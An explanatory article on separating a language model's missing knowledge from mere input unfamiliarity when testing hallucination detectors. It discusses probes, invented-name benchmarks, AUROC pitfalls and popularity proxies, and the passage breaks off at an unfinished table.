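# How to test whether a language model lacks knowledge or merely finds a question unfamiliar

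## Missing knowledge and unfamiliar input

A language model is a program that continues text piece by piece, using patterns from the large body of writing it was trained on. Sometimes it hallucinates, which means it produces fluent text that is false or unsupported by anything available to it. A common cause is a question whose answer the model never learned, so researchers who study hallucination need such questions. They usually get them by inventing people and places, by picking obscure real ones, or by asking about events after the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Most of these questions also look unfamiliar, so a high score on them doesn't show whether a method detects the missing knowledge or only the strange name.

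*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) studied Bielik, a family of Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The test set had 42 famous athletes, such as the footballer Robert Lewandowski, and 42 invented ones with believable Polish names in the style of "Roman Lewandowicz". Brzezinka asked the models who each person was, using the same question form each time and requesting a one-sentence answer. At the last token of the question (a token is a word or part of one), before the model began to answer, Brzezinka recorded its activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes as it processes text. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on these activations, then separated the famous athletes from the invented ones with an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00 on all four models (0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect).

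The smallest model's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the activations carry a sign of the model's own ignorance. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each of 42 famous athletes and had another model grade them strictly. The smallest model got all five right for none of the athletes, or for six under more lenient grading. The largest model did so for 19, or 33 under the lenient grading. Yet the probe scored 0.99 on the smallest model too. The zero may somewhat understate what that model knew, because the strict grader counted answers cut off by the length limit as errors, and a model can have an athlete's sport right while adding a medal that never existed. Still, the probe clearly separated the famous athletes from the rest on a model that could say very little about them reliably.

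### How a model recalls a fact

The network represents each token as a list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. Each layer has two main parts. Attention copies information between token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the list at each position separately.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, correctly complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" (the answer is "Apple"). They cut attention links at chosen layers and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Cutting the links from the final position to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers lowered this probability by up to 60%. Cutting the links from the final position to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%, and that effect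 peaked at earlier layers.

From these and related experiments, Geva and colleagues inferred a three-step process. Early MLPs enrich the last token of the subject's name with many associations. For "Joe Montana", the words closest to the enriched representation in GPT-J included "NFL" and "quarterback". Information about the relation in the question, such as ownership, then moves to the final position. Finally, attention in the upper layers extracts the attribute that fits the relation from the enriched subject. They examined only correct predictions and saw this kind of extraction in about 70% of them.

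Where these steps happen varies between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that in Qwen-based models the earliest attention layers contribute more to recall than the MLPs do. When testing for ignorance, the location matters less than the fact that enriching a name and extracting an attribute are separate operations. A name can call up dozens of associations without the one needed to answer the question.

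Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's Claude model has a circuit, on by default, that leads it to say it doesn't have enough information. Internal features for known entities switch this circuit off. If Claude recognizes a person's name but knows nothing else about them, these features may still become active and wrongly suppress the refusal, so Claude makes up a plausible answer.

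### Three levels

Ignorance, in the sense that matters for these tests, means that the model's parameters do not hold the fact asked for, however familiar the question looks. Input novelty means that the question, or a name in it, differs from what the model met in training. Novelty itself comes in two forms, and with fact knowledge that makes three levels at which a "known" and an "unknown" question can differ:

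- String oddness: the characters or tokens of a name are statistically unusual.
- Name familiarity: the model has, or has not, met this entity often enough to recognise it.
- Fact knowledge: the model does, or does not, hold the particular fact asked for.

The levels usually vary together, but any one of them can differ from the others. Several of the names below come from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which looked for internal signals of recognition in Google's Gemma 2 models. The last two columns show what one would expect of a large English-language model.

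| Question | String | Name | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport did Michael Jordan play? | ordinary | familiar | held |
| Which country does Giannis Antetokounmpo come from? | odd | familiar | held |
| Which team did Wilson Brown (an invented player) join first? | ordinary | unfamiliar | missing |
| Which sport did Michael Joordan play? | odd | unfamiliar as spelled | probably held |
| Who taught Robert Lewandowski in his first year at school? | ordinary | familiar | missing |

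Ferrando and colleagues found a signal that becomes active on names the model does not recognise, including "Wilson Brown" and "Michael Joordan". The signal correctly marks both names as unrecognised, but it is doubtful evidence of missing knowledge for "Michael Joordan", because the one-letter misspelling leaves it fairly clear whom the question is about.

Brzezinka's test set also included 42 real but obscure athletes, who help show how much of the athlete result belongs to each level. The probe separated famous from obscure athletes at 0.998 to 1.000. Every name in that comparison is real, so invented spellings cannot explain the score. But the probe also separated obscure athletes from invented ones, at 0.82 to 0.91, although the models presumably knew next to nothing about either group. Another measure, which needs no training and depends only on how concentrated the activity is across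 neurons, gave 0.70 to 0.82. Brzezinka treats that range as an upper limit on how much odd or implausible strings contribute to this measure's ability to tell famous athletes from invented ones, and notes that some of it may be partial familiarity with real name forms.

A classifier can distinguish real names from invented ones fairly well by their spelling, without using a language model. In a follow-up on 1,440 Polish names in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) matched real and invented names for length in tokens and trained a classifier on letter patterns alone, which reached an AUROC of 0.786. Probes on four language models reached 0.859 to 0.934 on the same task, so their advantage over the letter-pattern classifier was much smaller than their advantage over chance (0.5).

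Whether an entity exists is separate from all three levels. Sherlock Holmes, for example, never existed, but his name is very familiar. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes statements about fictional entities, which a model has probably encountered in books and other media, from statements about newly made-up ones.

### The cells that test sets leave empty

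Merging string oddness and name familiarity into a single question, whether the input looks familiar, gives a table with four cells.

| | Model holds the fact | Model lacks the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Michael Jordan's sport | Lewandowski's first schoolteacher |
| Unfamiliar input | "Michael Joordan", or a well-known fact in very rare wording | Anything about Wilson Brown |

The usual test sets take their answerable questions from famous entities and their unanswerable ones from invented or obscure entities. This fills the top left cell (familiar input, known fact) and the bottom right (unfamiliar input, missing fact), but leaves the other two empty or nearly empty. Questions about what a well-known person did after the training cutoff are a partial exception, because they pair familiar input with a missing fact. Familiarity and knowledge therefore vary together across the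 whole set. Adding more questions of the same kind does not help, since a thousand famous and a thousand invented athletes leave the same two cells empty as 42 of each. Filling them takes more kinds of question, about five in a workable design.

Which cell a question belongs in also depends on the model. Brzezinka ran the Polish names through two Gemma-4 models, which Google did not build around Polish. The measure of concentrated activity separated famous from invented names less well, scoring between 0.66 and 0.87 for athletes and musicians. Many of the "famous" athletes were apparently unfamiliar to Gemma. Labeling entities by testing the particular model avoids this problem. Ferrando and colleagues labeled an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. They concede that a model can guess an attribute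 correctly, or get the few tested attributes wrong while knowing others.

### Detectors and their scores

A detector is any method that predicts whether a model's answer is, or will be, wrong or ungrounded. The probe on Bielik's activations is a detector when it is used for this purpose. Some other detectors sample several answers and check whether they agree, while others use only the text of the question.

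A model abstains when it declines to answer or says that it does not know. Ferrando and colleagues call declining for lack of information "knowledge refusal", to distinguish it from declining for safety reasons. Abstention is a poor guide to what a model's activations contain. Across 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, the Bielik models declined twice and hedged once. Given the same prompts, Gemma-4-12B declined in all five samples for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but Gemma received it too, so much of the difference probably comes from how the developers tuned the models.

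AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector gives a random positive case, here a question the model cannot answer, a higher score than a random negative case, a question it can answer. A tie counts as half. Guessing gives 0.5, but chance alone can produce a higher score when researchers search through many layers and report the best one. Brzezinka shuffled the famous and invented labels and repeated the whole search many times, and the top 5% of those runs scored above roughly 0.72 to 0.74 for the probe. A result of 0.99 is therefore far above what chance would produce in such a search, while 0.70 is within its range.

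Suppose a yes-or-no detector reacts only to unfamiliar form, flagging 95% of questions that look unfamiliar and 5% of those that look familiar. In the usual test set, every unknown item looks unfamiliar and every known item looks familiar, so the detector flags 95% of the unknown items and 5% of the known ones. Among all pairs of one unknown and one known item, it ranks 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 correctly and 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 incorrectly. The remaining 0.095 are ties, which count as half correct and add 0.0475, for a total of 0.95.

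A yes-or-no predictor has only one threshold, as Muschelli (2019) notes in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, so its AUROC is simply the average of the share of unknown items it flags and the share of known items it doesn't flag. This again gives (0.95 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.95.

Let *u* be the share of unknown items that look unfamiliar and *k* the share of known items that do. The detector flags 0.05 + 0.9*u* of the unknown items and 0.05 + 0.9*k* of the known ones, so

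AUROC = 0.5 + 0.45 × (*u* − *k*).

| Unknown items that look unfamiliar | Known items that look unfamiliar | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.95 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.77 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

All three rows show the same detector on different test sets. When half the items in each class look unfamiliar, it scores no better than chance. A detector that responded to missing facts, flagging 95% of unknown items and 5% of known items regardless of how familiar they looked, would score 0.95 in all three rows. The usual test set can't distinguish between these two detectors.

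### What goes wrong in use

A product that relies on the familiarity detector because of its 0.95 score will make two kinds of error. The more harmful one is failing to flag a wrong answer because the name in it is familiar. Small Bielik models often identified a famous athlete correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won. The reader has little reason to doubt such an answer either. On Bielik, the probe was far worse at separating correct from wrong answers about famous athletes than at separating famous athletes from invented ones. When the correct and wrong groups each had at least eight athletes, its AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93 depending on the model and the grading threshold, with no consistent pattern. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports a similar weakness in LLaMA models, where detectors that use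 internal states drop to about 0.48 to 0.69 when the wrong answer rests on strong associations with the subject.

The opposite error is a false alarm. Misspellings, old-fashioned phrasing and rare transliterations of well-known names can set off a detector that reacts to how a question is written, even though the model may be able to answer it. The user then gets a needless refusal or waits for a search that wasn't needed, and this happens more often to people who write in unusual ways.

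Familiarity is still useful evidence of knowledge, because models tend to learn more about subjects that appear more often in their training data. In the follow-up study, a strict grader accepted 6% of the 11-billion-parameter Bielik model's answers about the least-viewed tenth of Wikipedia subjects and 68% about the most-viewed tenth. A probe that Brzezinka had trained only to tell real entities from invented ones predicted that model's wrong answers about real entities with an AUROC of 0.764. Sampling five answers and measuring how far they disagreed in meaning gave 0.805, but took much more computation. The familiarity score also kept some predictive value after Brzezinka controlled for page views and type of entity, both on this model and on Qwen3-14B. The Qwen result is less reliable, since most of that model's five answers were right for only 7 of 240 real entities.

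A score of 0.764 is well below 0.99, but it may be enough for a first filter that takes little compute. The probe needs only one pass over the question and can run before the model starts its answer, so a system could send questions with unfamiliar names to a search tool and let the others through. It hardly matters here whether a name is obscure or invented, because both call for a search or a refusal. Brzezinka recommends this use for the Bielik models but warns against presenting the same signal as a hallucination detector for answers about familiar people.

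## Questions about things that do not exist

Researchers often test models on invented names because the answers are easy to grade. A researcher grading an answer about an obscure real person has to find out the truth first, which can be slow. An invented person has no birthplace or career, so any specific answer is wrong.

Invention also gets around a second difficulty. Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders rarely know which facts a model had the chance to learn. For this reason Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, built a test set called UnknownBench, largely around concepts that don't exist. If nobody ever wrote about an animal called "Arachuito", no model can have learned how long it lives, and the label "unknown" holds for every model without testing each one. (ChatGPT gave it a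 lifespan of one to two years and identified it as the Brazilian wandering spider.)

The fact is certain to be missing only because the name is new, so a question set of this kind cannot separate ignorance from input novelty. Liu and colleagues defend synthetic concepts as a simulation of words and ideas that don't exist yet, which a model trained once will have to handle later. That is a good reason to test how models react to novelty, but a weaker reason to treat the results as a measure of missing knowledge.

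### Ways of making a name

The methods differ mainly in how much of a real name they keep. Liu and colleagues took names for animals, countries, foods, medicines, sports and general nouns from an online fantasy name generator and put them into fixed templates, producing 2,078 questions. A control group of 2,072 questions used the same templates with real things, so "What is the capital city of Eprurg?" was paired with "What is the capital city of France?" In another part of the set, they replaced a random noun in a real user's question, turning "What is the orange stuff on my sushi?" into "What is the orange stuff on my Wazzasoft?"

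With the matched templates, a detector can no longer use differences in form to identify unanswerable questions. It can still use the names, because "Eprurg" and "France" differ at once in how odd the string is, how familiar the name is, and whether the model has learned facts about it.

For *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) made up names by swapping words between entries within a database of more than 145,000 taxonomic records and within a list of about 250,000 medicines. This produced 2,000 names each for animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, including the animal "Penapis lusitanica". For businesses, events and products, they asked language models to invent names. Because a model often recognises that a name it invented doesn't exist, they rotated the work among three models, with two proposing names and the third combining them. Both methods can produce new names for each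 evaluation, which keeps the test from leaking into later training data.

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) is a larger and more recent set of more than 60,000 invented terms and entities, derived from 17 sources. To invent terms, Jung and Gonen split real words where a common prefix or suffix ends and joined the pieces, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" became "entermolecule". They then replaced half the words of a real term with real or blended words, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For entities, they collected two- and three-word patterns that recur in a category, such as "Methods in" for conferences, and attached a rarer phrase from the same category to make names like "Methods in Intelligent Human".

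Another method is to invent names letter by letter. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) did this with Markov chains, which pick each letter according to how often it follows the preceding ones in a list of real names. They used the invented names in statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", alongside true and false statements about real cities, medicines and words.

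| Method | Example | Check for non-existence |
|---|---|---|
| Fantasy names in templates (Liu and colleagues) | the country "Eprurg" | Inspection by the researchers |
| Words swapped between real names (Bang and colleagues) | the animal "Penapis lusitanica" | Search of the source database |
| Names written by language models (Bang and colleagues) | "Storyhouse", a bookstore in Hong Kong | Web search |
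| Recombined word parts and phrases (Jung and Gonen) | "entermolecule chemistry" | Search of a 2.3-trillion-token corpus |
| Letters drawn from a Markov chain (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad) | the city "Staakess" | Filtering against existing entities |

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call the statements with invented names "neither", a category they define by what a model knows. If *K* is the model's knowledge and φ a statement, φ is neither true nor false for the model when *P*(φ | *K*) and *P*(not φ | *K*) both fall below a threshold. This is close to ignorance as defined above, and it could apply to a statement about a very famous city. But nobody can read *K* directly, so in practice every "neither" example has invented names and every true or false example has real ones. Across 16 models, they trained a probe that finds a "neither" signal distinct from both truth and falsehood. The signal could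 mark either a lack of support or unfamiliar names, because the training examples don't separate the two. They say the examples with invented names need further validation, and suggest natural examples such as facts from after the training cutoff.

The same ambiguity affects studies that reuse these statements. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used them to train probes that sort a model's attitudes into belief, disbelief and suspended belief. They describe the invented names as a controlled form of indeterminacy "associated with unfamiliar content", which does not cover every way a model may suspend judgment.

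### Whether the thing really doesn't exist

A search can only show that a name is absent from the sources searched. A taxonomic database is a good place to look for a species because biologists register species. Bookstores have no comparable register, and a web search can miss a small store.

Jung and Gonen searched for each candidate in Dolma, a public collection of web pages, academic papers, books, code and encyclopedias. They looked for exact matches in four styles of capitalisation and discarded any candidate that appeared even once. For OLMo-7B, one of their test models, passing this filter is close to direct proof that a candidate is new to the model, because OLMo's developers trained it on the same version of Dolma. For the other models it is indirect evidence. Dolma ends in 2023, so the search misses terms coined later, and Jung and Gonen acknowledge that some of their concepts may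 exist outside the corpus.

A phrase nobody has written can still have a sensible meaning. One of the invented medical terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, and dermatitis is skin inflammation, so a model that explains the phrase as skin inflammation caused by levamisole has read it correctly. The grading still counts that answer as a hallucination if it has too few caveats. The principle that any specific answer must be false therefore holds well for "Eprurg" but less well for names made of meaningful parts. It also holds better for questions about dates and places than for questions about meaning, because a reader can't work out a date from the parts of a phrase.

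Human ratings are only modest evidence that the names look natural. Two fluent English speakers rated samples of the invented concepts and of rare real ones from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Invented | Rare and real | *p*-value | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms, plausibility | 3.89 | 3.50 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Terms, specificity | 3.06 | 3.25 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Entities, plausibility | 3.71 | 4.29 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
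| Entities, specificity | 2.64 | 3.62 | 0.02 | 0.55 |

Only the last difference, that invented entities were vaguer than real ones, is statistically significant. But the comparison included just 10 rare real terms and 12 rare real entities, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The κ column gives the raters' agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. The raters barely agreed on the plausibility of terms. Also, a name that looks ordinary to two people may still break into a sequence of tokens to which a language model assigns a very low probability.

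### How models answer

On UnknownBench, GPT-4, the best model of 2023, refused 65.1% of the unanswerable questions and 12.1% of the answerable ones. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, before any tuning as an assistant, refused both kinds at nearly the same rate, 7.4% and 7.1%. Its chat version refused 25.5% and 10.1%. The tuning probably added few facts, so most of the change must be in how the model responds to questions it can't answer.

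Bang and colleagues measured how often 13 models treated invented things as real. All 13 accepted the mixed names more often than the model-written ones. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the mixed names and 19% of the model-written ones, and Claude 3 Haiku accepted 69% and 10%. The models had no knowledge of either group, so ignorance cannot explain the gap. A likely reason is that a Latin species name or a drug name is believable even to someone who has never seen it. But the two groups also cover different subjects, so the way the names were constructed may not explain the whole gap. Subject matter certainly distorts some of the scores, because Gemma models declined questions about invented medicines as they do questions about medicines in general, and the scoring counts this as recognising a gap in knowledge.

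Jung and Gonen tested 21 models, six of them on the full set and the rest on subsets of roughly 1,000 concepts. They asked whether a thing exists, what it means, when it arose or took place, and where. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each answer abstained. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that did not. For the six models on the full set, the rates in per cent were:

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place | Average |
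|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 13.8 | 10.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 20.8 | 16.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 50.5 | 23.7 | 38.5 | 33.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.5 | 73.3 |
| All six | 16.2 | 33.4 | 22.0 | 28.7 | 25.1 |

Without Gemma 3, the average rate falls from 16.2% to about 10% for existence and from 33.4% to about 23% for meaning.

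The tenfold spread between Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 is more informative than the averages. All six models equally lack knowledge of these invented concepts, apart from the occasional phrase whose meaning can be guessed. Differences in their scores, and any ranking based on them, therefore reflect something else, such as how readily each model answers when it does not recognize a name.

The gap between the existence and meaning columns supports the same conclusion, since both columns cover the same concepts. "What does X mean?" assumes that X exists, and the models often accepted that assumption. The effect is larger in some of the models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B, on its low reasoning setting, wrongly accepted only 4% of invented terms when asked whether they exist, but it gave a meaning for 55% of them and a place of origin for 73%. So a made-up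 answer doesn't prove that the model failed to recognize the name as strange.

More reasoning appeared to help. On the medium setting, the rate fell to 41% for meaning and 44% for place. But Jung and Gonen could score only the answers that the model finished within the length limit, and it finished 80% of the meaning questions and 25% of the place questions. The unfinished ones may well have been harder.

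Neither larger size nor specialist training reliably lowered the rates. Among the Qwen 3 models, the rate for questions about the meaning of terms fell from 23% at 1.7 billion parameters to 8% at 14 billion, then rose to 14% at 32 billion. The 70-billion-parameter Llama explained 51% of invented terms, and the 8-billion one explained 26%. A medical version of Gemma 3 4B did much better than the original on invented medical terms (47% against 90%), but a medical version of Mistral did worse than its original (76% against 67%), as did a legal version on legal terms (90% against 64%). Larger size or more training gives a model more real facts, but also more material for explaining an invented term such as "pericline circuit".

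Jung and Gonen read 64 of the abstentions and found that 11 still contained false or invented statements about related things. For example, Qwen 3 8B's answer to a question about a "Delta Air train crash" correctly cast doubt on the event, but added an apparently invented story about a Delta plane grounded by a train derailment in 2017.

None of these three test sets has results for a model released in 2026. The newest models in PhantomBench date from 2025, and their rates shouldn't be assumed to hold for current models. Results on other questions suggest that hallucination more broadly persisted after those models. *HalluHard* (2026) covers long conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding, and gives average hallucination rates of 58.8% for GPT-5.2 and 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025. With web search, the rate for Opus 4.5 fell to 30.2%. Those questions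 concern real subjects, so the figures don't show how the same models would treat an invented one. Search probably helps with invented subjects too. Jung and Gonen noticed that chat products with web search often abstain correctly on invented concepts, presumably because the search finds nothing.

### Invented concepts as stand-ins for rare ones

Jung and Gonen argue that invented concepts, such as "entermolecule chemistry", can stand in for rare real ones, which are harder to collect and grade. This matters because users seldom ask about invented concepts but often ask about rare diseases and minor court cases. They counted a concept as rare if it appears at most 15 times in Dolma, and as common if it appears at least 500 times. Across 64 settings (eight models, four kinds of question, and terms and entities separately), abstention rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with those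 for rare concepts and at 0.322 with those for common ones.

A correlation of this kind could arise without any recognition of missing knowledge if some models simply decline more often than others, on invented and rare concepts alike, and there is good evidence that they do. Jung and Gonen found that the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. In HalluLens, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 13% of invented names on average but refused 83% of questions drawn from Wikipedia, while GPT-4o accepted 42% and refused 4%. Across all 13 models, the two rates correlate at about −0.70. Some of the refusals on Wikipedia questions surely reflected missing knowledge, because a small model won't remember everything in its training data.

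A comparison in *KGHaluBench* (2026) comes closer to holding knowledge constant. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the benchmark's entities correctly, but Llama described 30.0% incorrectly and Gemma 58.7%. That leaves abstention rates of about 31% for Llama and 3% for Gemma, so models with the same measured breadth of knowledge can differ greatly in how often they abstain.

Does this tendency explain the 0.755? If abstention on common concepts measures it, the published figures allow a partial test. A partial correlation is what remains of the link between two quantities after allowing for a third. With *n* for invented, *r* for rare and *c* for common concepts, the partial correlation is

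(ρ*nr* − ρ*nc* ρ*rc*) / √((1 − ρ*nc*²)(1 − ρ*rc*²)),

where ρ*nr* is 0.755 and ρ*nc* is 0.322. The remaining term, ρ*rc*, links rare and common concepts, and its value turns out to matter little. The expression is smallest when ρ*rc* is about 0.43, and even then it equals 0.72. So a tendency to decline everything, as measured on common concepts, accounts for very little of the correlation.

However, abstention on common concepts is an imperfect measure of that tendency. Most of the models rarely abstained on them, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. When they did abstain, it was often because the question didn't fit the concept, such as a question about the date of something that has no date. The 64 settings also come from only eight models, so they provide much less evidence than 64 independent observations would.

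The more serious difficulty is that models could differ in a narrower tendency, to decline when a name looks unfamiliar. This would make abstention on invented and rare concepts rise and fall together across models and leave abstention on common ones mostly unchanged, which is the pattern in the data. The correlation therefore supports using invented concepts to predict which models will be cautious with rare names. It doesn't show that models decline specifically when they lack the fact. Declining is never a mistake when the disease is invented, but it is when the disease is rare and the model has learned the fact requested.

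A correlation also doesn't measure how high the abstention rates are. If every model abstained half as often on rare concepts as on invented ones, the correlation would be perfect, but using invented concepts as a stand-in would still overstate the models' caution on rare ones by a factor of two. Brzezinka's probe of obscure and invented athletes also showed that the two groups are not interchangeable inside a model. A better test would check whether a single model abstains more on rare facts it lacks than on rare facts it knows.

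### "It does not exist" and "I do not know it"

A test set made only of invented things doesn't distinguish a claim about the world, such as "There is no such species", from a claim about the model's own knowledge, such as "I don't know that species", because both are acceptable answers to every question. PhantomBench, for example, instructs its judge to count both expressions of uncertainty and objections to the question as abstention. A model that denied the existence of everything it didn't recognise would get a perfect score on such a test, but it would also deny the existence of real things it didn't recognise, such as a patient's rare disease.

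Which answer is right depends on how complete the model's knowledge of the category is. There are about two hundred countries and a large model has read about all of them, so it can safely say that Eprurg isn't one. No model has met every species or every bookstore in Hong Kong. Suppose that 90% of the names users ask about are real, and that a model never recognises an invented one. Let *s* be the share of real names it does recognise. The chance that an unrecognised name is nevertheless real is then

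0.9(1 − *s*) / (0.9(1 − *s*) + 0.1).

For countries, with *s* at 0.99, this gives an 8% chance that the name is real, so a denial will usually be correct. For species, with *s* at 0.5, the chance is 82%, so a denial will usually be wrong and "I don't know it" is the better answer. If every name in a test set is invented, the chance is zero and overconfident denial never lowers the score.

About a third of UnknownBench consists of questions with false premises, such as "Name a reason why human blood is colorless?", paired with sound ones, such as why it is red. Nothing in the colorless blood question is unfamiliar, and a model has to know what colour blood is to reject it, so the question tests knowledge the model has. Liu and colleagues nevertheless combined these questions with the ones about invented things in a single refusal rate. GPT-4's rate of 65.1% therefore reflects both how well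 it uses a fact to reject a bad question and how well it notices that a fact is missing.

Well-known fiction helps separate familiarity from existence more cleanly, because fictional places and newly invented ones are both unreal, but only the fictional ones are familiar. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* compares statements about places such as Bikini Bottom, the undersea city in a television cartoon, with statements about newly invented places. One batch of invented names roughly matched the fictional names in how often each pair of letters occurs, and another matched the real names. The models still assigned lower probabilities to the words in statements about the invented places. Matching letter pairs can make a name look less odd, but it doesn't make the name familiar.

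The researchers then placed 100 statements of one type before a true statement about a real city and asked the model whether that statement was true, false or neither. The model had accepted the true statement without the added text. After statements about invented cities, the median model withdrew its acceptance in 51% or 53% of cases, depending on the batch. After statements about fictional cities, it did so in 27%. Definitions of words showed a similar gap. Fictional cities such as Bikini Bottom don't exist either, so non-existence can't explain why invented ones such as "Eustapor" had a larger effect. Familiarity is the most likely cause. The experiment measures how easily a model abandons a correct judgment and doesn't directly test whether it lacks a fact.

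The same fictional places would be useful for testing a detector. Bikini Bottom doesn't exist, but a model that knows the cartoon can say which ocean it is in. A detector of missing knowledge should not flag that question, and neither would a detector of unfamiliar names. A detector that does flag it is probably responding to the city's non-existence.

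## Questions about obscure but real things

Questions about minor singers, little-known scientists and small companies use real names, so a detector can't score well on them just by spotting names that sound made up. The questions also have true answers, so a detector that flags every unfamiliar name will sometimes be wrong.

Using obscure real names instead of invented ones doesn't remove the problem of rarity. Obscure names seldom appear in training data, and some, such as unusual surnames and transliterated place names, still break into odd sequences of tokens. Brzezinka's results on athletes showed that a probe can easily tell famous names from obscure ones. Questions about real things also have answers that may have been in the training data, so a tester can't be sure the model lacks them. For example, a minor singer's record label is probably on Wikipedia, which nearly every developer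 trains on.

### Popularity as a stand-in for exposure

Exposure is how often a name or fact appears in a model's training data. Outsiders can rarely measure it, so researchers turned to public measures of fame. PopQA, a question set that Mallen and colleagues published in 2023, covers about 11,000 entities and records page views for its subjects' Wikipedia articles. Models tend to answer questions about much-viewed subjects better, and page views became the usual measure of popularity in this research.

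Page views measure how popular a question's subject is, though, not how well known the fact is. Every question about Robert Lewandowski gets the same count, whether it asks for his sport or his first schoolteacher. If researchers label questions about little-viewed subjects "unknown", they are sorting them by name familiarity, which they need to hold constant.

Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained their own models, so they could check page views against the actual training data. They built 12 small models, with up to 1 billion parameters, on English Wikipedia alone, and marked where each entity appears in the text. They found some mentions through Wikipedia's own links and others with software that matches names to entities and works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. This let them distinguish "Buffalo" the football team from Buffalo the city, which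 a plain text search can't do. Over 97% of the passages they retrieved for an entity were about it, but for text searches that share fell as low as 84% or 27%, depending on the method.

Researchers counted the passages that mention the subject, the answer, or both for each PopQA question. The number mentioning both tracked a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy better than page views or the count for either entity alone. The same held for models trained on data beyond Wikipedia. This would be expected if a model learns a fact from passages that connect the subject to the answer. A model can therefore have had almost no exposure to a particular fact about a famous person.

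Even this count is a rough guide to what a model knows. A passage can mention a player and a city without saying that the player was born there. Gottesman and colleagues also found that the model learned some facts that appeared only 1 to 10 times in a stretch of training and forgot some that appeared more than 1,000 times. Their models are tiny by current standards. They answered about 7% of PopQA correctly, and 66% of the questions whose subject and answer often appear together. Larger versions did better on facts whose subject and answer shared at least 100 passages, but hardly any better on rarer ones. This pattern may not hold for models hundreds of times larger.

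Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted names in a far bigger collection, the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train the open OLMo 3 models. This collection is a later version of Dolma, the corpus that Jung and Gonen searched for their invented terms. Mozafari and colleagues sampled people, places, organizations, artworks and products, and kept the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned of each type, 2,000 entities in all. They then compared the counts with page views and with the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model's judgments of which of two entities is more popular. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and equal 1 when the order is identical.

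| Compared with mentions in the training data | All entities | Least mentioned | Most mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| The model's pairwise judgments | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

The correlation of 0.76 overstates how well page views track how often an entity is mentioned, because the sample leaves out entities between the two extremes. Suppose a measure ranked every much-mentioned entity above every little-mentioned one but ordered the entities within each group at random. If ranks run evenly from 0 to 1, their variance is 1/12. The two groups have average ranks of 1/4 and 3/4, so the variance between groups is 1/16. The correlation would be (1/16) / (1/12) = 0.75, almost the same as the observed figure.

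Page views can distinguish a world-famous entity from a very obscure one, but they are a poor guide to which of two obscure entities appeared more often in the model's training data. For obscure people, the correlation was 0.003. Correlations normally weaken somewhat within a narrow group, but a researcher who picks "unknown" questions by page views is working in this range. Mozafari and colleagues counted names and asked about popularity, so their results concern name familiarity and don't show which facts the models could recall.

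### Sorting questions by testing the model

The alternative is a model-specific label, which comes from testing the model itself. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) did this for three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two older sets of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They showed the model three solved examples and then collected six answers to each question. The model generated one answer by always choosing the most probable next token and the other five by sampling with moderate randomness. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. They labeled a question "known" if all six answers were correct and "unknown" if none were, and set the rest aside as uncertain.

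| Model | Question set | Known (6 of 6) | Uncertain (1 to 5) | Unknown (0 of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
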